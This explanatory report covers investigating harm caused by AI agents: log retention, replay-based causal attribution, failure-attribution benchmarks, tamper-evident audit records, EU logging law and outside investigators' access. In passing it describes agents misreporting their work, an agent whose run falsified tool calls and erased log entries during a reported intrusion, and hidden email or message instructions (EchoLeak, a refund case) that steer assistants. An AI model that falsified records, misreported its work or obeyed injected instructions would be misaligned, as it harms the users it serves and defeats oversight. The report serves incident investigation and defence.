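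Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. The case supports giving early notice, provided the first notice makes clear that its findings may change. Waiting can also cause the affected organisation to lose its own evidence. If Services Australia had kept its logs for only 90 days, the entries for 19 June would have expired on 17 September. Its staff were still checking the logs against OpenAI's account on 18 September.

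Official inquiries into the breach have so far produced more proposals than findings. On 12 October, a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies. The recommendations include considering deadlines for reporting such incidents but don't yet create a duty to report them, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government did not publish the full review with the recommendations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the review established why government systems had missed the agent, the government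 did not make the answer public then.

### How long do records need to last?

Suppose a firm's discovery lags follow an exponential distribution with a median of 60 days. Half of all eventual discoveries then come within 60 days, half of the rest within the next 60, and so on. The share that takes longer than *t* days is 2^(−*t*/60), which is also the share that comes too late if the firm deletes its records after *t* days:

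| Records kept for | Discoveries that come too late |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 71% |
| 90 days | 35% |
| 180 days | 12.5% |
| 259 days | 5% |
| 365 days | 1.5% |

With this distribution, about one discovery in ten would take at least 195 days, as in the storage case. A firm that deletes its logs after 90 days can expect to discover some consequences after the relevant logs are gone.

The 60-day median is invented, and a firm that estimates the median from its own past cases will probably get too low a figure. If it has used agents for only 120 days, it can't have seen a longer lag. Suppose its agents acted at a steady rate throughout and the true median is 60 days. The median lag among the cases discovered so far would be about 26 days. Using that figure, the firm would expect 90-day retention to be too short in 9% of cases, when it would really be too short in 35%.

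Real lags may also not be exponentially distributed. For example, some mistakes surface only at a yearly audit, and six months of records would not help with those made more than six months before the audit.

### Why recent agents look safer than they are

The discovery lag also distorts comparisons between agents. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions eventually cause harm that someone notices. With a median lag of 60 days, only 29% of those harms will have been noticed 30 days after the action, so the rate will appear to be about 0.6%. Compared with year-old actions by an equally dangerous agent, these actions will seem more than three times as safe.

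The simplest remedy is to count, for both agents, only the harms that people noticed within 30 days of each action. This makes the comparison fairer, but it ignores every harm noticed later. It also makes an agent look worse if the firm has started to monitor it more closely.

Chapelle (2014) developed a way to use the recent data in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising*. Someone who clicks on an advertisement may buy the product days later, so a click without a purchase is not yet a failure. Applied to agents, the model treats an action without known harm as one of two things: an action that will never lead to noticed harm, or one whose harm nobody has noticed yet. If *p* is the probability that an action eventually leads to noticed harm, the probability that none is known after *t* days is:

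(1 − *p*) + *p* × 2^(−*t*/60)

The first term covers actions that never lead to noticed harm, and the second covers those whose harm will be noticed later. Chapelle's method estimates *p* and the typical delay together by finding the values that make the observed data most likely. Both values can vary with the type of case.

If the firm already knows how long harms take to surface, it can use a simpler calculation to correct the rate. Suppose it has 1,000 actions that are 30 days old, with 6 known harms, and 1,000 that are 120 days old, with 15. The raw rate is 21 in 2,000, or about 1%. But only 29.3% of the harms from the newer actions and 75% of those from the older ones should be known by now. The 2,000 actions therefore provide as much information about the rate as 293 + 750 = 1,043 actions whose outcomes are all known. Dividing 21 by 1,043 gives a corrected rate of about 2%.

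The method assumes that the delays follow the chosen distribution and that harms from recent actions surface as quickly as similar harms did before. Recent data alone can hardly test these assumptions. A known rate of 0.6% after 30 days fits both a 2% risk with a median lag of 60 days and a 1% risk with a median lag of 24 days. After 120 days, the known rate would be 1.5% in the first case and about 1% in the second, so the firm could begin to tell them apart. The method also leaves out any harm that nobody notices, and the companies in Anthropic's review might never have noticed the harm on their own.

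### Early signs of late harm

A firm may be able to use early signs to predict harms that have not yet surfaced. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine several short-term outcomes into a prediction of a long-term one. They tested this on a job training programme in California and found that employment rates over the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years.

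A firm could use the share of an agent's changes that users reverse within a week. Suppose older runs show that 10% of reversed changes eventually led to harm, compared with 1% of the others. Users reversed 11% of the old agent's changes and reverse 5% of the new one's. The predicted rates of harm are:

- Old agent: 11% × 10% + 89% × 1% = 2.0%
- New agent: 5% × 10% + 95% × 1% = 1.45%

Predicting eventual harm from early signs requires two assumptions. Among changes with the same early signs, the eventual harm must not depend on which agent made them. The relationship between the signs and the harm must also be the same now as in the older runs.

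The first assumption would fail if the new agent made just as many mistakes but described its work more convincingly. Users would reverse fewer of its changes, which would make it look safer in the calculation. Given how often agents misreport their work, a firm should check the prediction against outcomes as they become known. Reversals would also have given no warning in the storage case, because people rarely open a backup folder until they need it. A failed attempt to restore a file from the backup would have been a better early sign.

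### Finding harm before the records expire

A firm can have its software flag consequential actions as they happen and keep those records longer. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% seemed irreversible. If all records were the same size, keeping that 0.8% for two years and the rest for 90 days would take about 6% more storage than keeping everything for 90 days. Keeping everything for two years would take eight times as much. Flagging would need more storage than this estimate, because an investigator also needs the steps around each flagged action. Longer retention also leaves more personal data to protect, and the law may set a minimum period.

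Flags work only for actions that someone recognises as consequential. Anthropic thought its exercises were isolated from the internet, so an attack on a company's database would have looked like ordinary progress on the task. A firm can partly compensate by keeping a short summary of every run that includes details such as the outside addresses it contacted and the files it changed.

Firms can also schedule checks on outcomes, with at least one shortly before the records expire. These checks should examine the system itself, because the record of the agent's actions may be incomplete. In the storage case, a reviewer who looked only at the deletions in the transcript would have found nothing wrong, but trying to restore a file from the backup on 22 May, day 80, would have revealed the loss with ten days left to copy the service log.

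When a firm learns of a new kind of failure, it should search its old runs for other cases:

1. Stop the scheduled deletion of old records.
2. List every place where runs are stored, including runs that nobody thinks were affected.
3. Test the search on known cases, and on invented ones that its designers haven't seen.
4. Search the runs, then have people read a random sample of those that the search did not flag.
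5. Report which periods have no surviving records, so that nobody takes an empty result to cover them.

If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, the January run would have been gone by the start of May, almost three months before the company began its July review. Any other run from before 24 April would also have been gone by then.

### What the firm lost on day 90

In the storage case, the folder was gone within an hour, and the 11:00 size reading already showed it. Nobody compared that reading with the earlier ones, so the whole 195 days was a delay in noticing. The storage service deleted its log on about 1 June, day 90. Until then, the firm could have used the log to answer several questions:

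| Question | With the service log | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| When did the folder disappear? | Probably to the second | Between 10:35 and 10:55, if the agent or the engineer deleted it |
| Whose credential deleted it? | The agent's or the engineer's | Unknown |
| Had the firm already revoked the agent's rights? | Clear, unless the times were within the clocks' margin of error | Unknown |
| Did the agent delete it directly, or did a background job? | Clear only if the time settled it or the job had its own credential | Unknown |
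| Did anything else disappear at the same time? | Every other deletion that the service logged | Only what the folder listings and size readings show |

The service log would have been no more useful if the firm had discovered the loss on day 91 instead of day 195, but the delay mattered for other evidence. In June, the engineer might have remembered whether the folder was there at the takeover, and a colleague's laptop might still have had the log that recorded when its copy disappeared.

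## Which of many steps made the difference?

Suppose the storage service's log had survived and showed that the agent deleted the backup folder at 10:44 with its last token. The firm would know which request removed the folder, but the deletion also depended on other steps. Someone had given the agent delete rights, and the service accepted its token after the firm had withdrawn those rights. To judge how much each step mattered, an investigator has to work out what would have happened without it.

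### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the agent had not sent its request, the folder would still have been there at 11:00, so the request caused the loss. The test works well in simple cases but can go wrong when there are two causes that were each enough to produce the outcome, a later act by someone else, or a failure to act.

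Suppose a bank locks an account whenever a fraud-checking agent flags it, and two agents flag the same account at the same moment. If one agent had not flagged the account, the bank would still have locked it because of the other's flag. The but-for test therefore implies that neither flag caused the lock, even though nothing else caused it.

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* defines causes using structural equations, which state how each fact depends on others. In this example, the only equation needed is that the account is locked if A or B flags it.

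| | Agent A flags it | Agent B flags it | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | Yes | Locked |
| Without A's flag | No | Yes | Locked |
| Without B's flag | Yes | No | Locked |
| Without either flag | No | No | Open |

Their original definition lets an investigator test A's flag in an imagined situation where B did not flag the account. In that situation, A's flag decides whether the account is locked, so it counts as a cause. B's flag counts as a cause for the same reason.

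*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) introduced a simpler version that lets an investigator hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. B did flag the account, so removing A's flag alone doesn't change the outcome. The account would have stayed open only if both flags were removed, so the two flags together are the cause, and each is part of it.

The simpler version also helps when one cause acts before another can. Suppose an agent deletes a folder at 10:44, and a clean-up program that would have deleted it at 11:30 finds nothing there. The folder would have been gone by noon anyway, so the agent's deletion fails the but-for test. But the investigator can hold fixed the fact that the program deleted nothing. The folder would then have survived without the agent's deletion, so the deletion is a cause.

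The but-for test may yield more causes than an investigator wants when someone else acts after the agent. Suppose an agent enters the wrong account number for a supplier. The bank warns an accountant that the name doesn't match, and the accountant sends the money anyway. The money would not have gone to the wrong account if either had acted correctly, so both are causes under the but-for test and under Halpern and Pearl's definition. To decide who bears more responsibility, an investigator needs other evidence, such as whether the accountant saw the warning.

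Counting omissions can produce even more causes. If anyone at the firm in the storage case had compared the size readings on 3 March, the firm would have noticed the loss that day. Everyone's failure to compare them could therefore count as a cause of the delay, even for people who had never heard of the readings. An investigator would naturally single out whoever was supposed to check them, which depends on a rule about who should have acted. Halpern and Hitchcock accept in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) that judgements about actual causes can be partly subjective without causation itself being completely subjective. An investigator can at least state the rule so that others can dispute it.

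### Running the agent again

The but-for test asks about a run that never took place. For an agent, an investigator can sometimes produce that run by replay. A single rerun shows little, because agents behave partly at random, so the investigator needs many:

1. Restore the saved state from just before the action, including the agent's input and the files it could reach.
2. Let the agent continue many times with the action in place.
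3. Restore the same state, replace the action with a substitute, and let the agent continue equally often.
4. Compare how often the harm follows.

Suppose an agent that was tidying a disk wrote itself a note that every folder over a year old was obsolete. It later deleted a folder that its firm needed. The investigator replays the run with the original note and with a substitute that tells the agent to ask first:

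| Note | Runs | Runs that delete the needed folder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 45 | 0.9 |
| Substitute | 50 | 5 | 0.1 |

The difference is 0.8, or between about 0.64 and 0.88 after allowing for chance. This is the average effect of the original note compared with this substitute in the simulated situation. It doesn't prove that the note caused the one real deletion, because the agent sometimes deleted the folder without the note.

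These figures put a lower bound on how likely it is that the note made the difference. About 90 in 100 runs with the original note end in the deletion, compared with about 10 in 100 with the substitute. So at most about 10 of those 90 runs would have ended in the deletion with the substitute, and the note made the difference in at least about 80 of them, or 89%. This applies to the real run only if the simulation reproduced its circumstances. If the real agent had also read an email that is missing from the saved state, the true figure could be quite different.

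An investigator who tries enough replacements can make almost any step look like the cause of a failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible if at least one replacement turns failure into success. If reruns succeed by luck one time in ten, ten attempts would produce at least one success 65% of the time, even for a step that made no difference. Comparing the share of reruns that succeed with the original step to the share that succeed with replacements avoids this problem.

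### Which step should the investigator replace?

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer service agent that receives a message with hidden instructions to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund caused the harm, but the agent had decided to do so one step earlier.

Shah's method keeps everything before a chosen step, lets the model choose that step again, and continues the run many times. This also gives the model a new chance at every later step, so an unimportant early step can seem to matter. With invented numbers, the results might be:

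| Step the model chooses again | Runs that end in a refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% |
| Decide to refund | 40% |
| Issue the refund | 100% |
| Write the confirmation | 100% |

Repeating the lookup reduces refunds only because the agent then also makes its decision again. Shah therefore picks the latest step where choosing again still clearly changes the outcome, and in this case that step is the decision.

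This rule can't divide responsibility between two steps that cause harm only together. For that, Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages how much each step adds over every order in which the steps could be fixed. Suppose harm requires two mistakes, and the model makes each one 30% of the time when it chooses again:

- With neither mistake fixed in place, harm follows in 9% of runs.
- With one fixed, harm follows in 30%.
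- With both fixed, harm always follows.

Fixing either mistake first adds 21 percentage points, and then fixing the other adds 70. Averaged over both orders, each mistake gets credit for 45.5 points. Shah's program gave 44 and 45 in a simulated test. So far he has validated the method only on simulated systems whose causes he knew in advance, and his demonstrations use mock tools.

### What defeats replay

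A replay may be impossible or misleading for several reasons:

- The model may no longer be available, like the one that METR could not query after the Hugging Face intrusion. A newer model might behave differently in the same state.
- The outside world may have changed. Websites, prices and people's replies will differ, and a replay that uses live services could repeat the harm. A simulated service avoids that, but it may not respond as the real one did.
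- The saved state may be incomplete. It may lack a background job, a login or part of what the agent had read.

All three become more likely as the discovery lag grows.

Missing state can be hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, used a fixed script in place of the AI model and saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

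The computer drew its random failures from a fixed sequence of numbers, but the saved states did not record its position in that sequence. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, every copy matched the original. An investigator should therefore compare a restored run with the original, since copies may agree only because they are all missing the same information. The final scores were identical in every case, so comparing only the scores would have missed the problem. The researchers did not test whether such differences would change how a model behaves.

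Editing only the transcript can also mislead. If an agent damaged a file and the investigator removes that mistake from the transcript, the file is still damaged in the replay. The replay then measures the effect of the agent's memory of the mistake, but not the effect of the damage.

### Finding the step by reading the transcript

Testing every step of a 200-step run 50 times would take 10,000 continuations, so researchers have tried having AI models read the transcript to find the decisive step. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. A model has to name the agent responsible and the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. According to Shah, the best early accuracy at naming the step was about 14%. *TRAIL* instead tests whether models can find and classify errors throughout a transcript, and early AI reviewers did poorly on it.

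Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report much better results on Who&When in *DeFA*. Their method identified the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the exact step in 52.7%. It maps how each step used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards. In one run, an agent overlooked a film in a table of rankings that another agent had retrieved, and a later step reported five matching films instead of six. The method correctly chose the step where the agent overlooked the film.

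Three other benchmarks show how much the results depend on the test:

- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, present TraceElephant, which includes the agents' inputs and a working copy of each system for replay.
- Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected much longer runs, with an average of 156 recorded steps.
- *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the start of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only errors that turn success into failure.

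| Benchmark | Failed runs | Errors | Best exact-step score in these papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Natural | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Natural | 33.3%, with replay |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | Natural | 24.1% |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | Inserted | 80.3%, on 300 text runs |

The developers of each method or benchmark measured these scores themselves, and none used the strongest models available in late 2026. On LongRCA Bench, the best method identified the responsible role in 51.1% of runs, while always choosing the most common role for each type of task would have scored 40.3%.

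The high score on inserted errors may not carry over to real failures. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, built a simple word-based classifier that read each step without seeing the rest of the run. It still found 95% of the inserted errors in one of the two Who&When Pro systems that record reasoning, and 100% in the other, where GPT-4.1 found 58.8%. In another benchmark, the classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors and GPT-4.1 found 48.1%, but on natural errors the classifier found only 20.0% and GPT-4.1 found 54.5%.

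When Xu and Gao moved one of the clues, the scores of models they had trained on the benchmark's answers fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of models without that training fell by at most 9. This doesn't show that Deng and colleagues' method relied on the same clues, but a high score on inserted errors alone can't establish that a model traced the cause.

A method that shows its evidence may be more useful to an investigator. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a program derives rules that a run should satisfy and checks each step against them. A model then uses the list of violations to choose the critical step, and a person can check the same list.

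### What happens when the log is incomplete?

The Who&When benchmark records what agents wrote, but not the full input they received. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of its cases. On their own benchmark, removing the inputs and the descriptions of each system reduced accuracy in identifying the responsible agent from 66% to 54%, and the responsible step from 30% to 17%. Adding replay to the full transcript raised accuracy for the step from 30% to 33%.

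In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) removed information from artificial runs in which they knew where each error began. Given all the information, five models found the exact origin between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time. Given only the fields that fit two common logging formats, the models still detected nearly every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time.

Zhu and Pu also created pairs of runs that had different origins but looked identical in the remaining log, so the only justified answer was that the origin could not be determined. Telling the models to answer only if they had enough evidence reduced the rate of unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three of the five models, but the other two still named an origin every time.

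Both tests removed details from steps but left the steps in the log. If the decisive step is missing from the log, as it may be in the storage case, a model that must choose a recorded step will be wrong.

### Why experts disagree

People reading the same long transcript often choose different steps. When two annotators labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they agreed on the role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. Experts later reviewed the disagreements, but the benchmark's 24.1% still looks less poor beside these figures. Annotators agreed more closely on TraceElephant, scoring 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

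Some disagreement comes from the definition of a decisive step. Suppose an agent invents a fact, and a second agent assigned to check facts misses it. LongRCA Bench counts the step that introduced the error as decisive, while TraceElephant counts the failed check, because the run could still have recovered until then. A method could therefore give the same answer on both benchmarks and be right on only one.

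*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for many failures, there is no single correct answer to which step was responsible. Three experts marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and just one expert marked 56.1% of them. Some of this disagreement may reflect how strict each expert was, since they could mark as many steps as they liked. In other cases, they disagreed about the right approach, such as whether an agent should have searched the web before writing code. The paper proposes ranking steps by how many experts marked them, which gives developers a place to start without hiding the disagreement.

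### Is there one decisive step at all?

Looking for the one step that caused a failure may be misleading when the failure has several organisational causes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent is sometimes the wrong unit to blame. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,600 runs, which found that poor coordination and flawed system design did as much harm as individual models' errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Hu, Shukla and Huang) adds that a coding agent may also fail because of ambiguous instructions, an unreliable test or a broken environment.

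At PocketOS, the agent's request was the decisive step in the transcript, but the token and the API let it succeed. If a report named only the request as the cause, PocketOS might change the agent's instructions and leave the next agent with an equally powerful token.

This is a good objection to reporting only the decisive step, but an investigator can report both that step and the organisational causes. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes failure categories that include the agent, its authority, the environment and governance, and lets reviewers name a primary cause and contributing ones. Finding the decisive step can also lead to organisational causes, because it shows which service accepted the request and under whose authority. Replay can test some of those causes. In the PocketOS case, for instance, an investigator could run the agent in a copy of the system with a token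 limited to the test environment, and see how often it still deleted live data.

Some organisational changes would help even when nobody can identify the decisive step. In the storage case, the firm can ask whether its data would have survived under each candidate history:

| Change | A: agent, before revocation | B: agent, after revocation | C: engineer | D: background job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
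| Tokens stop working when the firm withdraws rights | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the job used the agent's token |
| The agent has no rights over backups | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the job used the agent's token |
| The firm keeps a second copy that neither the agent nor the engineer can delete | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the protected second copy would have saved the data whoever deleted the folder.

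## What should be recorded in advance, and who should see it?

A protected second copy would have saved the firm's data, but it would not have shown who deleted the original. The firm needed records set up before 3 March to show that. The abstract of a talk on planning for AI incidents, published by NIST (2026), lists prompt logs and an inventory of agents' tools among the things to prepare in advance.

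### A minimal record of one action

A short record of each consequential action could answer most of an investigator's questions without keeping everything the agent read and wrote. Suppose the firm had kept such records and history D was true. The agent started a background job at 10:45, and the job deleted the folder at 10:52, two minutes after the engineer took over. The record might have looked like this:

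| Field | Entry | Histories it rules out by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Run and agent identity | Run 73, storage agent, background job 2 | C |
| Model version | The exact version behind the agent | None |
| Request | Delete the folder "backup" and its contents | None |
| Result, confirmed by the storage service | Deleted 41,200 files | None |
| Permission decision | Accepted the agent's token, valid until 10:54, without checking current rights | C, unless the engineer had the agent's token |
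| Who was in control | The engineer, since 10:50 | A |
| State before and after | Folder present at 10:51, gone at 10:53 | A |
| Time | 10:52:14 on the storage service's clock | A |

Identifying D requires both the time of the deletion and the job's identity. The time rules out A, and the job's identity rules out C. Together they also rule out B, because a deletion by a background job after the takeover counts as D.

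The other fields are still useful. The request shows whether the job named the folder or removed it under a broad rule, such as deleting everything unopened for a year. The confirmed result shows that this request removed the folder. An investigator needs the model version to replay the run or to find other runs that used the same model.

The scaffold should record the identity, model version and request before it sends the request. The storage service can add its decision, the result and the time, using a shared identifier. If the action crashes the agent's machine, the unfinished record survives if the scaffold stored it elsewhere. The control field can come from a log of control intervals. The identity field is most reliable if each job has its own credential.

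### Making later changes visible

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published in October 2026, METR argues that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical. One common protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous one:

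fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(content of entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:45, agent starts job 2 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:52, job 2 deletes "backup" | 7c1e | 94ab |
| 3 | 10:55, engineer closes the task | 94ab | e03d |

If someone later changes "backup" to "temp" in entry 2, that entry's fingerprint becomes, say, 51f0. Entry 3 still contains the original fingerprint, 94ab, so the mismatch reveals the change.

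Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the fingerprints of entries 2 and 3, so the firm should regularly send the latest fingerprint to another organisation. A rewritten chain would not match that outside copy, because it would not end in e03d. The copy would also reveal the deletion of entry 3, which the chain alone would not, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves.

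A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false when the software wrote it. In the runs behind the Hugging Face intrusion, it would have preserved the falsified tool calls and passed every check. With frequent outside copies, it could have shown that container resets had erased entries, but not what those entries contained.

A chain also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. If the scaffold never logged the background job, the other entries would still match. An investigator needs an independent record, such as the storage service's log, to notice either problem.

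A firm may want to prove that one entry is genuine without showing the rest of its log. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a proposed format for agents' records, describes its hash chain as a simpler version of the structure used by Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Those logs combine the fingerprints (hashes) of entries in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million, the operator needs to supply only about 20 other fingerprints. With a simple chain, it would have to supply data for every later entry.

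### Existing formats and drafts

Many developers already monitor software with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. It records each operation as a span, with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, requires its customers' agent spans to include a conversation identifier, an agent name and an operation type.

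These conventions cover many of the identity, request and time fields. But the nine operation types that Honeycomb lists don't include permission decisions, takeovers or file snapshots. Developers can add their own fields for these, though other firms' tools may not recognise them. A span produced only by the agent's software also doesn't provide the storage service's confirmation.

OpenTelemetry still labels the agent conventions as in development. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced a field called `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry advises software that uses version 1.36 or earlier not to switch by default, so two logs from the same week may use different names for the same field. An investigator who searches for only one name could miss the records that use the other.

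Several proposals for agent audit records are Internet-Drafts, the IETF's working documents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and a level of trust, with the records linked by a hash chain. Another draft, Proof-of-Behavior, adds signed receipts and a policy check before each action. A signature shows which key signed an entry, but a program that holds the key can still sign a false entry.

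IETF's *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* comes closest to covering the five questions of a reconstruction. It argues that existing audits often capture isolated events, and that an agent's record should link the user's intent, the delegation, the authorisation and the execution. Hood's *AGTP-LOG* (2026) proposes a log that the audited party can't forge. The log covers events such as an agent's creation or revocation, so a firm would need a separate record for a deletion.

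None of these drafts is an adopted standard. Under the IETF (2026) rules, a draft is valid for at most six months, and others should cite it only as work in progress. A firm that uses one now should keep a copy of that version so that a later investigator can interpret the fields.

### Records that help explain why

The minimal record shows what happened and on whose authority, but an investigator usually also wants to know why. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for this, developed at Harvard University and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators look beyond an individual's mistake to the conditions that led to it. The framework separates three kinds of cause:

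| Kind of cause | What it covers | Possible example in the storage case |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffold | The scaffold doesn't tell the agent that it has lost its rights |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | The firm asks the agent to tidy up but doesn't mention backups |
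| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent mistakes the backup for an old duplicate |

"Cognitive" refers to flaws in an agent's observable behaviour and doesn't imply that a model thinks like a person. One incident can have causes of all three kinds, and different people may be responsible for the remedies. In the storage case, the scaffold's developer could have it report revocations, and the firm could write clearer instructions.

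Ezell and colleagues ask developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep far more than the minimal record:

- Activity logs should contain the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including any reasoning.
- System documentation should include a log of changes to each new model version, covering its training and its scaffold.
- Tool records should show what the agent tried to do, how it gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after its use.

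An incident report would contain less, giving the exact versions of the model and system, basic facts about the tools, and settings that affect randomness. The framework doesn't specifically ask for a record of each permission decision or of who was in control, so a firm would need to add those.

The framework's test case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffold had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. They recommend examining the model's reasoning, although even a complete record of that reasoning might omit what influenced the model.

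### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. In the version adopted in 2024, three articles matter most:

| Article | Who it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
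| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, which use a system in their work | Keep the logs they control, with the same minimum |

Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change these periods. Because of the 2026 amending regulation, a firm should check the current wording of all three articles before relying on them.

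The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. According to Leaseurope, which represents Europe's leasing industry, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for changing the Act.

Even then, many agents will fall outside these duties. An agent that tidies a firm's files, for example, is probably not high-risk. If the six-month minimum had applied in the storage case, the firm could still have deleted its logs on 3 September, eleven days before it noticed the loss. For most systems, Article 12 describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks, but doesn't list the fields they must contain.

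The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text. The exemption probably covers most of the training and evaluation runs that produced the best-documented incidents. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is debatable whether an evaluation that reaches the internet by mistake counts as such a test.

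### Who should see the records?

METR published its proposals for outside investigators on 28 July 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to be able to:

- run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- see complete transcripts or the environments in which the incident happened;
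- interview the company's staff;
- use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents.

For still deeper investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR wants to know how training produced the behaviour as well as what the agent did, so good logs alone would not be enough. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts.

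METR's investigation at OpenAI fell well short of these proposals because METR could not run the main model. Anthropic later agreed to broader terms for an eight-week investigation of its own incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. Transcripts from other periods help investigators judge whether an agent's behaviour was unusual.

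In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, but Anthropic can redact limited categories of information, including customer data and some details of its models' design. Anthropic therefore has less control over the findings than OpenAI had, though no law required it to grant the access.

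Every additional party with access to the records is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and tried to reach its internal data in May through a system it had exposed by mistake. The May attempt failed, and METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. This risk is a good reason to have investigators read the most sensitive records on the company's premises, but it doesn't justify letting the company choose which records they read.

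On 2 September 2026, US congressman Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had failed to release logs he had requested. A week later, US senator Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Publishing complete logs could expose working attack methods and other people's data. Regulators could receive them privately, but Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse such records, and that private findings do little for accountability unless someone publishes at least part of them.

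### The costs of keeping more

Storage costs depend heavily on how a firm stores the model's inputs. Suppose a run has 200 steps and each adds 2 kilobytes to the input. If the firm saves the complete input at every step, it stores the early steps again and again:

2 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 40,200 kilobytes, or about 40 megabytes

Saving only what each step adds takes 400 kilobytes, a hundredth as much. An investigator can still rebuild every input, as long as the scaffold also records each time it shortens or summarises earlier steps. A minimal record might take 2 kilobytes per consequential action. If 0.8% of steps are consequential, as in Anthropic's sample, the record averages about 3 kilobytes per run, plus any file listings.

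Transcripts make privacy harder to protect because they may contain customers' messages, medical details or an employee's searches. The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, so a firm can't treat its logging duties as permission to keep everything. Deletion also conflicts with tamper protection, since removing a name from a chained entry changes its fingerprint. One solution is to store personal details separately and put only their fingerprint in the chain, so that the firm can later delete the details without breaking the chain. The firm should add a random value to the details before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that value along with them. Otherwise, someone could identify a person by trying a list of likely names.

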